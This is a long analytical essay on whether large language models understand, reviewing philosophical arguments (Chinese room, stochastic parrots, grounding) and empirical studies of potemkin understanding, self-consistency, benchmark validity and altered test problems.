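The *other minds reply*, which is close to Turing's answer to Jefferson, is that people should judge a computer by its behaviour, as they judge each other. If the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, the same evidence counts against the premise that nothing in the room understands. Searle answers that the question is what understanding is, not how people detect it. This is a fair answer to anyone who infers from the room's success that it must understand, but the only thing it gives an examiner to check besides behaviour is whether a machine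 runs a program.

Searle does give behaviour some weight. He says that if a robot behaved just like a person in a wide range of situations, it would be rational and even irresistible to think that it had mental states, if we knew nothing else about it. He would change his mind if he learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. People attribute minds to dogs and apes partly because of how they behave and partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours. On Searle's view, then, an examiner who knows that a computer runs a formal program already has grounds to discount its pass.

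### Rules that nobody wrote

Schank's group wrote down what they knew about restaurants, but an LLM gets what it uses to answer the same questions from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts text well. Searle's conclusion is meant to cover this case too, because he says that no purely formal principles, whatever they were, would be enough for understanding. A person could do an LLM's arithmetic by hand and would learn no Chinese from it. A network with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly two steps of arithmetic per number to produce each token, so at one step a second, a single token would take more than 6,000 years.

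Training does make some of Searle's supporting claims less plausible. He held that any meaning in a computer's symbols exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. That was easy to believe when programmers typed facts about hamburgers into a program. An LLM's developers didn't decide what any of its internal numbers should stand for, and most of those numbers come from the way people use words.

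Block's complaint about borrowed intelligence also applies less well to LLMs, since no programmer thought of their puns. Millière and Buckner point out that LLMs produce text that isn't in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise, so they are not literally Block's machine. But LLMs do memorise some passages word for word, so they may still answer a familiar question from something like a small look-up table.

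Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that language models refute Searle's argument. A rulebook links shapes to shapes, with nothing in between that could amount to meaning, but an LLM represents each word by thousands of numbers that place it on a kind of map. Nonzero gives a simplified example with two numbers for each animal, one for how deadly it is and one for how fast. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). The rattlesnake's distance from the scorpion is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, and its distance from the tiger is √(2² + 7²), or about 7.3, so the map puts the rattlesnake closer to the scorpion, as most people would.

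Searle could reply that people add the labels "deadly" and "fast", and that someone working through the arithmetic would see only 8 and 3. Nonzero answers that many models now also handle images, so they can recognise an apple in a photograph and suggest what to bake with it. But this is the robot reply again, and Searle's answer to it applies however good the camera is. The disagreement is about the definition of understanding. Nonzero counts a system as understanding if it processes information in broadly the way a brain does when a person understands something, which depends on what happens inside the network. Searle holds that no discovery about a program's internal organisation could be enough to show that it understands.

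Nonzero also points out that Searle later described his argument as showing that programs aren't sufficient for consciousness, a word the original version didn't depend on. If understanding requires experience, the map of words doesn't settle whether a machine understands. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, instead takes the view that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, and doesn't claim that AI models have experiences.

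Searle's position still has defenders. Millière and Buckner cite the philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus, who argued in 2024 that LLMs' sensitivity to the statistical properties of words, not to their meanings, best explains what the models do. Unlike Searle's argument, hers depends on evidence about how the models work, so it would no longer be convincing if researchers showed that a model's answers depend on internal states that track the things its words describe.

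### Words without the world

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a related argument in 2020 that doesn't depend on what computers are. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict how each person will reply. It then cuts the cable and answers one person in the other's place.

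The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment does well at small talk. When the islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can send back praise, because praise usually follows such messages. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it can't help. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between words and something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on words has no way to learn meaning.

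In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", which became the most famous phrase for this view. *Stochastic* means governed by chance. They said the model strings together bits of language according to how often they go together, without any reference to meaning.

The bear example is now a poor test of the argument. Current LLMs can give sensible advice about bears and sticks because they were trained on far more text than two islanders' messages, much of it by people who have met bears. Bender and Koller could reply that LLMs only have more patterns to draw on. But then neither an LLM's good advice nor the octopus's failure to give any would be evidence of whether the system understands meaning.

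Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that "stochastic parrot" suited early language models but that people should now drop it. Newer models write out intermediate steps, use them to continue, and can notice and correct errors, whereas parrots don't learn from their own utterances. Kempt and Lavie also worry that the phrase encourages the public to underestimate what these systems can do, and therefore their risks. They still think that LLMs lack grounding, the connection between words and the world that Bender and Koller's octopus is missing. Their argument is mainly about reasoning and leaves open whether the models know what they are reasoning about.

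Other philosophers reply that text already connects a model to the world. On Saul Kripke's theory of names, someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist can still refer to Feynman, because they picked up the name through a chain of people that leads back to those who knew him. Millière and Buckner report that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this theory to LLMs. If a model belongs to our linguistic community, its word "bear" can refer to bears through the people who wrote its training text, even if the model has never encountered a bear.

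Kripke's theory requires speakers to intend to use a name to refer to the same thing as the people they got it from, and it is unclear whether an LLM can intend anything. Some philosophers answer that the model's design serves the same purpose as this intention, since its makers built it to continue existing patterns of use. Others drop the requirement. New names also pose a difficulty. If an LLM draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names part of the picture, no earlier speaker can have given that name its reference.

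Even if the chain holds, it shows only that a model's words are about things. A photocopy of a letter about bears is also about bears, but the photocopier understands nothing. To explain what else is needed, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a model's internal states can represent the world if training selects them for helping to produce factually accurate answers, as training on human preferences may do. On this view, a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. A photocopier has no such history, and Bender and Koller's octopus, which learned only to predict messages, doesn't seem to have one either.

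Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue instead that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. They point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though none exist. This account works better for "justice" than for "red". Block himself had developed a version of the idea, but his also included relations to what a person perceives and does, which a model trained only on text doesn't have in any straightforward way.

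### Do models connect words to experience as people do?

Nobody can point at justice or theory, and some psychologists think that people understand such abstract words through experiences, including emotions. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested whether LLMs do anything similar. They asked 21 models to give four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, using the same instructions that people had received in an earlier experiment. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and motor properties, internal states and emotions, social properties, and verbal associations.

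The models gave far more verbal associations than people did and far fewer internal states and emotions. Chlapanis and colleagues also checked whether models gave each kind of answer for the same words as people. They measured this with a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they show no such pattern. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, while the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 235 abstract words and different categories, the best models reached 0.37 and people 0.92. Larger models were no closer to people, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

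The models did much better when the researchers asked about the connections directly. The researchers asked how strongly a model related each of 751 nouns to emotion, colour, morality and eleven other things. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with about 0.87 between groups of people. For the 93 words that appeared in both kinds of task, models reached 78% of the human level when giving ratings but only 32% when listing what came to mind.

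So the models have much of the information about which words go with which experiences, but they don't mention it the way people do. Models without the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant were moderately closer to people, so that training may explain some of the difference. Models that could process images still differed from people.

Someone who thinks that understanding a word requires the experiences behind it would have expected these results, but they are less of a problem for an ability-based account. A lawyer who thinks of "court" and "law" when she hears "justice" doesn't understand the word any less than a neighbour who thinks of anger. To show that the models misunderstand these words, an examiner would need to find questions that the models answer wrongly because they leave out the emotions.

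## What an exam score shows

Examiners set a short exam and conclude from the mark that a candidate understands much more than the questions covered. They rarely search for the questions that a candidate with a particular misunderstanding would get wrong. This inference works well enough for human candidates that hospitals and courts rely on it. AI companies now report their models' marks on many of the same exams, but a model's high mark supports the same conclusion only if models misunderstand things in much the same ways as people.

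### Why a short exam works for people

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, put this inference into mathematical form. Take the haiku, a poem whose three lines have five, seven and five syllables. Let X be the set of all strings of text that bear on the concept, such as possible definitions and possible poems. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function

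f: X → {0, 1}

which gives 1 to the strings that someone with that interpretation would accept and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f∗, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that a human might have, including the mistaken ones.

Nobody could check a candidate's verdict on every string in X, but an examiner doesn't need to, because people misunderstand concepts in a fairly small number of orderly ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. So the examiner needs only enough questions to ensure that f∗ is the only member of F_h that gives the correct answer to all of them. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a *keystone set* if none of them is superfluous.

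Suppose people had only three interpretations of "haiku": the correct one, one that requires eight syllables in the middle line, and a lax one that accepts any three short lines. The table shows the verdicts under each interpretation, with an LLM's verdicts in the last column.

| String | Correct (f∗) | "5-8-5" | "Any three lines" | An LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
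| A poem with 5, 7 and 5 syllables | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A poem with 5, 8 and 5 syllables | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A poem with 2, 7 and 5 syllables | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The definition in the first row is a keystone set by itself, because only a person with the correct interpretation accepts it. The poem in the second row is not, because the person with the lax interpretation also gets it right. The LLM answers the first three rows correctly but accepts a poem whose first line has two syllables, which no human in the table would do after getting the others right. Mancoridis and colleagues call it *potemkin understanding*, after the sham Potemkin villages, when a model answers a keystone set correctly but its interpretation still differs from f∗.

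The last row is based on a real answer. After GPT-4o defined a haiku correctly, the researchers asked it to fill the blank in a poem whose first line was "___ man". The other lines had seven and five syllables, so the first line needed five and the blank needed four, as in "Melancholy man". GPT-4o suggested "Old", which has one.

If F_l is the set of interpretations that LLMs might have, a keystone set for people is also a valid test of LLMs when F_l = F_h. This condition is stricter than necessary. A model that took a haiku to have nine lines would have an interpretation that perhaps no human shares, but it would reject the definition in the first row and correctly fail the exam. The exam is invalid only if some model's mistaken interpretation gives the right answer to every keystone question. Someone who took "plus" to mean Kripke's quus would pass any ordinary arithmetic test, but teachers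 can ignore this possibility because no pupil makes that mistake. For machines, someone has to find out which mistaken interpretations actually occur.

Without any assumption about F_l, we can expect a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions to get about 95% on other questions drawn from the same source. This prediction doesn't extend to most of what people ask an LLM about a contract or a rash, since they seldom ask it exam questions.

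### Correct definitions, wrong examples

The haiku question illustrates a larger experiment on seven models, which companies released in 2024 and early 2025. Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy (sticking with a failing project because of what one has already spent on it). They treated a definition as the keystone, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Whenever a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers checked whether it could also use it in three kinds of task:

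- *Classifying*: saying whether an example really is a case of the concept.
- *Generating*: producing an example that meets certain conditions, such as a game with a given number of players.
- *Editing*: changing or completing an example so that it fits the concept, or so that it doesn't.

The *potemkin rate* is the proportion of these questions that the models got wrong, except that the researchers doubled it for classifying. A model that guessed would get half the yes-or-no questions wrong, so doubling makes 1 stand for guessing. The rate was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing. The models therefore misclassified about 28% of the examples and failed 40% of the generating and editing tasks.

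In some of the mistakes, GPT-4o stated a rule correctly and then broke it. It explained that the first line of an ABAB poem rhymes with the third, but when it completed one, it paired "out" with "soft". It then correctly denied that these words rhyme. It also stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but when asked for a third side to go with sides of 7 and 2, it answered 4. The answer had to be between 5 and 9.

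A model could make such mistakes because it has one stable but wrong idea of a concept, or because its ideas conflict. To tell these apart, the researchers asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether what it had produced was an example. Their *incoherence* score is the proportion of cases in which the two responses disagreed, again doubled so that 1 stands for guessing. The nine models averaged 0.22, which means they contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time.

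They also built a test that needs no human marking. It starts from questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. When a model gets a question right, it writes five related questions, answers them and grades its own answers. It also writes and grades slightly wrong answers, in case it marks everything correct. Each unexpected grade counts as a potemkin. The average rate was 0.62 on the doubled scale, so about 31% of the grades were unexpected.

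Mancoridis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound. If a model marks its own answer as incorrect, it has made a mistake in either the answer or the marking. If it marks a wrong answer as correct, the test misses the mistake. In their example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a question about two people, where a great-grandfather of one was the brother of a great-grandfather of the other. It answered that they were third cousins, then marked this as incorrect. The mistake was in the marking, since great-grandchildren of brothers are third cousins.

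| Model | Classifying (doubled) | Generating | Editing | Incoherence (doubled) | Automated test (doubled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
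| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 0.03 | 0.66 |

### How much of this is misunderstanding

These figures don't establish that the models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never would. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they report no human scores on the same tasks. People can recite a definition they can't use, as Ryle's chess player recites maxims. If F_h includes someone who has memorised the definition of a haiku but accepts any three lines as one, the definition alone is not a keystone set even for people, and the examiner would also have to ask about a poem.

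The researchers anticipated part of this objection. They simulated stricter keystone sets, which required up to four correct classifications as well as the correct definition, and checked whether models that passed could answer ten further questions. The stricter sets helped only modestly. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the problem goes beyond memorised definitions, although without human results nobody can say how much better people would have done.

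The framework also makes no allowance for slips. The function f assigns one fixed verdict to each string, so a single wrong answer makes f differ from f∗. By that standard, a poet who once miscounts a line doesn't understand haikus. A teacher would want to know whether the mistake recurs and whether the pupil notices it when asked to look again.

Slips also inflate the result of the automated test, because a model has two chances to make one. Suppose it answers 19% of its own questions wrongly and, independently, gives the wrong grade 19% of the time. Its grade will be unexpected whenever it makes exactly one of these mistakes, which happens in 2 × 0.19 × 0.81, or about 31%, of cases. These error rates would therefore produce the published 0.62. The figure may well be a lower bound on how often the model makes some mistake, but not on how often it misunderstands a concept. The keystone is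 also very weak in this test, because guessing gets a four-option question right one time in four.

Some of the tasks need skills besides understanding. To complete a haiku, a model has to count syllables, and LLMs process text in tokens that often don't match syllables. A person who is bad at counting syllables can still know what a haiku is. In the bias task, the models classified 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioural scientists had labelled these posts, but whether a stranger's complaint shows a bias is partly a matter of judgement, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements. Neither explanation accounts for the failure on the triangle task, which needs only a sum that GPT-4o could easily do.

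The scores for *reasoning models*, which companies train to write out intermediate steps before they answer, weaken the claim that incoherence is the underlying problem. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself about its examples only 1.5% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so 2% of the time, yet it failed 52% of the editing tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o contradicted themselves most but had the lowest error rates at editing. So even in these results, a model's coherence poorly predicted whether it was right.

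So a correct definition was weak evidence that a 2024 model could use the concept. The general argument doesn't depend on how high the error rates were. An exam written for people relies on an assumption about how candidates go wrong, and a company that reports an LLM's score on it has usually not checked whether that assumption holds for the LLM.

### Newer models and the trouble with consistency

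In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a subtly wrong version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping words. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 74.6% of the correct definitions and rejected 63.0% of the altered ones. GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected 96.2% of the altered definitions, but also 83.7% of the correct ones. Averaged over the two kinds, Opus was right 69% of the time and GPT-5.2 56%, while random guessing would give 50%.

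The models may still know these terms. The prompt that Ejaz and colleagues print has a space for the definition but none for the term it defines. A model given only a description of a variable that fixes how a neural network is built and trained, without the word "hyperparameter", has some reason to object. Some of the wrong acceptances also seem to come from charitable reading rather than ignorance. The standard defines standby redundancy as keeping spare parts idle until a failure occurs "in a primary element". When the researchers deleted those last words, GPT-5.2 with reasoning supplied the missing idea in its own explanation and accepted the definition, as a knowledgeable colleague might.

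In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) again tested for self-contradiction, this time with ten mostly newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They ran 3,951 tests of what they call *generator–evaluator self-consistency*, using 491 concepts from five benchmarks. In each test, a model must produce something with a stated property and then judge whether the result has it. For example, it rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then answers the new question. Some models rewrote the question as instructed and then chose a different option.

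Since guessing does better on some tests than on others, Mancoridis and Hitzig adjusted the scores:

adjusted consistency = (C − p) / (1 − p)

where C is the observed rate of agreement and p the rate that guessing would produce. If a model agrees with itself 95% of the time on a yes-or-no test, its adjusted score is (0.95 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.9. The models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own examples of a concept and 0.67 when they judged their own non-examples. On the scale of the earlier experiment these scores would correspond to an incoherence of 0.11 and 0.33, so newer models on average were not clearly more coherent, though the concepts were different. The averages hide a wide range. GPT-5 scored 0.96 and 0.91, while Mistral Large scored 0.64 and −0.44, which is worse than guessing.

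Consistency is useful to engineers. If a programming assistant reviews its own code by a different standard from the one it used to write it, the review is hard to interpret. But consistency doesn't ensure correctness. A person who believes that haikus have a 5-8-5 pattern will consistently write 5-8-5 poems and judge them correct.

Mancoridis and Hitzig therefore compared consistency with actual mistakes, using medical cases in which doctors had confirmed that an AI model's answer contained an error. They measured how often each of their models reproduced these errors, and adjusted for differences in medical knowledge using a standard benchmark on which the models averaged 90%. The more consistent models reproduced more of the errors. In their statistical model, the odds of reproducing an error roughly triple as consistency rises from 0 to 1, so a rise of 0.1 goes with odds about 12% higher.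 If there were no real connection, chance would produce one this strong in about 4% of such studies.

Much of the effect came from one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges what it has written. Many of the doctors' examples have the same fault. When deciding how urgently a patient needs care, models were often broadly right but left out the warning signs that should send the patient to hospital. A model that accepts its own incomplete explanations scores as consistent, and it would also be likely to leave out such warning signs. It may simply tend to say yes, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate this tendency from consistency.

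The connection holds between models but not within them, so knowing that a model is especially consistent about one medical concept doesn't help to predict its errors about that concept. The study included only ten models, so a few unusual ones could have strongly affected the result. It doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it more dangerous, but it does give good reason not to treat consistency as a substitute for having someone check the model's answers.

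### Measuring a quality nobody can see

Psychologists have long had to justify treating a test score as a measure of something broader. In 1955 the American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that tests of qualities such as reasoning or anxiety need *construct validation*. The "construct" is the quality being tested, which, unlike length, researchers can measure only through its effects.

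*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) explains Cronbach and Meehl's approach and applies it to LLMs. They held that a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a web of expected relations with other constructs and with things people can observe. A test is valid to the extent that its scores behave as the web predicts. If the forty-word school spelling test measures spelling, pupils who do well on it should also make few spelling mistakes in their essays. Finding that they do is *convergent* evidence. Their marks should also have little to do with how neat their handwriting is, and finding little connection is *discriminant* evidence. If neat writers got higher marks for the same spellings, the teacher would be measuring handwriting as well.

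A reasoning benchmark would have to pass similar checks. In the theory of human abilities that Freiesleben starts from, people who reason well also tend to have good working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In the same theory, reasoning should be largely independent of emotional intelligence. Freiesleben proposes that researchers write down such expectations before they build a benchmark. They would design tests for narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism, and combine the results into a reasoning score. They would then check whether the scores of many models are related as expected.

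Suppose a model scores very high on reasoning but very low on working memory, as some studies have found. The benchmark may be poor, or the theory may be wrong about LLMs, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. But there is a difficulty similar to the one with keystones. Psychologists established the network of related abilities by testing people, and abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Freiesleben accepts this and expects the network to change. In the meantime, using the human version at least keeps the word "reasoning" close to what most readers will take it to mean.

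Other psychologists want more than a pattern of correlations. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that a test measures a quality only if the quality exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Someone with a model-based account of understanding will find this attractive, because it makes the test's validity depend on what inside the candidate produced the score. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too strict for LLMs at present, because researchers have traced only fairly narrow behaviours to particular mechanisms inside them.

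Most benchmark designers haven't attempted either kind of validation very seriously. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, summarise a review of 445 LLM benchmarks that Andrew Bean and colleagues published in 2025. More than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they were measuring, or no definition. Slightly less than half had no reported argument or evidence that they measured it. Branford and Kraft go further than the review when they conclude that many benchmarks are "largely useless". A benchmark whose designers never validated it may still be valid, but readers can't tell whether it is, which is reason enough not to draw conclusions about a model's reasoning from its score on a "reasoning" benchmark.

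Convergent evidence is easy to find in LLMs but can mislead, because bigger models do better on nearly everything. Scores on two benchmarks can rise and fall together across models even if the benchmarks have nothing in common except that size helps with both. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) finds that this problem has misled earlier attempts to extract abilities from benchmark results. Researchers who used psychologists' standard statistical methods often got a single dominant "ability" that was little more than the model's size.

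Kearns builds a statistical model in which size affects a set of underlying abilities and the abilities affect the scores, with some allowance for measurement error. On results from a large public leaderboard, the model removed the dominant factor and fitted the scores better than the psychologists' method. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than a rival method from computer science. This is an advance because it allows a claim about validity to fail. But the evidence is all benchmark scores, so it can't show that the abilities matter outside benchmarks.

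### From benchmarks to a job

Cronbach and Meehl's approach also covers *criterion validity*, which is whether a score predicts the outcome people want it to predict. If a company chooses an LLM to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score, models with higher scores should make fewer mistakes on those forms. For a benchmark of "real-world" ability, the natural criterion is how well a model does real work.

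FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra saturated Tier 4, its hardest part, so the tier can no longer distinguish between the best models. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, gave the score as 97.6%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98%. Branford and Kraft point out that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath's creation and, when it announced an earlier model's results in 2024, had given only a verbal promise not to train on the problems. Training on test problems is a legitimate worry with any benchmark, and Goodhart's law gives another reason for it, but it is a poor explanation of the 2026 score because OpenAI's models have also solved problems whose answers nobody could have leaked.

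Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI then gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Its staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. They still consider this a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work if it had come from an employee.

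A second round in November included newer versions of both. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two models are roughly level at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. So in this case the index did not predict a large difference in the quality of the work.

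One reason may be that a single number hides a model's particular strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167. The overall ranking would have misled an employer who needed a programmer.

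Hong and colleagues found that models did better when a task was clearly defined, as in programming and data analysis, and worse when it called for judgement. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart that was hard to read. When GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models, it capped their output length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

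A student who did this would seem not to have understood the purpose of the experiment. Yet GPT-6 Astra could very probably have explained in an exam why a run that someone cuts short is weak evidence about ability. If so, the mistake resembles a potemkin, except that competent people sometimes misread their own experiments too. To call it a distinctively machine-like misunderstanding, we would need to know how often researchers make the same mistake and how often GPT-6 Astra repeats it when the set-up changes.

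The study's eleven tasks, all from one research group, can't represent work in general, and some failures may reflect house style or missing context more than a lack of understanding. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task before the first round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore leaves out a task that a model could usually do.

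## Tasks on which shallow methods and understanding give different answers

An examiner who suspects that a candidate relies on a shortcut can look for a question on which the shortcut and understanding would give different answers. In the classic example, from the early 1900s, a retired Berlin schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten taught a stallion called Hans to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans could apparently add, tell the time and work with fractions. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, and in 1904 a commission of experts found no sign of trickery.

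The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried questions whose answers the questioner didn't know. In one series, the questioner held up cards showing numbers for Hans to tap out. Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner had seen the card, but only 8% of the time otherwise. Pfungst worked out that the questioners, including von Osten, unknowingly leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up a little when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans stopped when he saw them straighten up.

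Pfungst could not have found out whether the horse could add by having people who knew the answers ask it more sums, because a horse that could add and a horse that watched its questioner would have given the same replies. He could run the control without knowing what the cue was, as long as he suspected that the answers were coming from the people in the room and made sure that none of them knew the next one. With language models, it is much harder to find something so simple to withhold.

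### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, who compared a giant book of sums with a short pamphlet, proposed a test of this kind for language in 2010. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, present it as an alternative to the Turing test that leaves no room for bluffing. A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, such as these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
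- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The candidate has to say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. A program that always chose the first noun would get exactly one of the two right. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random, so any trick that ignores the changed word has a 50% chance of success.

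Levesque and colleagues also tried to exclude tricks that use the changed word. They replaced the racecar with a delivery truck in a sentence about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. They called a good schema "Google-proof", meaning that a large collection of text would probably not help a program answer it. They thought a program would have to work out that things fail to fit when the contents are too big or the container is too small to do better than guess. They considered claiming that anything that passed was very probably thinking, but settled for the weaker claim that it was behaving in a way that shows thinking in people.

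In 2016 no program in a public competition did much better than chance. In May 2019 a system reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and in November another reached 90.1%. Both used language models further trained on similar pronoun problems. Levesque and colleagues had expected success to come from programs that store common-sense knowledge explicitly and reason with it, although they hadn't required this.

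Two of the test's creators, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, later co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), which concludes that solving the schemas is no substitute for common-sense reasoning, let alone intelligence. The paper also concedes that several critics had been right from the start. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a 2011 email that the challenge would attract clever techniques for one narrow kind of sentence and leave the problem of understanding untouched. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, had predicted that a smart graduate student could solve the challenge, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that reached 72.5%.

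The scores alone don't show that the 2019 systems lacked common sense. Tests of their successors on other material give better evidence. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, finds that language models do well on standard tests of what pronouns and other expressions refer to, but often fail after slight changes that wouldn't confuse a person. The schemas' designers had excluded only the shortcuts they could think of, chiefly word order and words that often appear together. A network trained on billions of sentences may use regularities that no designer would think to exclude.

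### Altered problems

Examiners can also take a problem that a model solves and change something that shouldn't matter. In 2024 researchers at Apple built GSM-Symbolic, which turns problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. In a harder variant they added a remark that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

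The worst-affected model lost more than 60 percentage points on problems like this, while OpenAI's o1-preview lost less than 20. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) takes the results as a sign that models relied far more on matching surface symbols than on working out the problems. That is reasonable for the weaker models, but o1-preview's smaller loss suggests that this was a fault of particular systems rather than language models in general.

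Trick questions have since become much less effective. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 questions about everyday situations, many with misleading details. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7% on it. The SimpleBench team used to claim on its website that this score beat every model's, including Claude Fable's 81.9%, but has now crossed that claim out.

Altered questions still reveal unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that researchers at Google wrote in families of four close variants. One question shows several mugs of coffee and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each family was based on a question that most people would find easy but that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at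 least once.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 86%. The same five models got every family of variants right at least once, so they seem to have the necessary abilities but not use them every time. Occasional random slips could explain a drop of this size, since a model that is right 97% of the time would give four correct answers in a row only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

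Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A model that miscounts steaming mugs in a picture may still understand what steam is. Extra reasoning time helped much less with these questions than with text, which also suggests that models had trouble seeing the picture. The result matters a great deal to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, but it is weaker evidence about understanding.

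### Physics with one law changed

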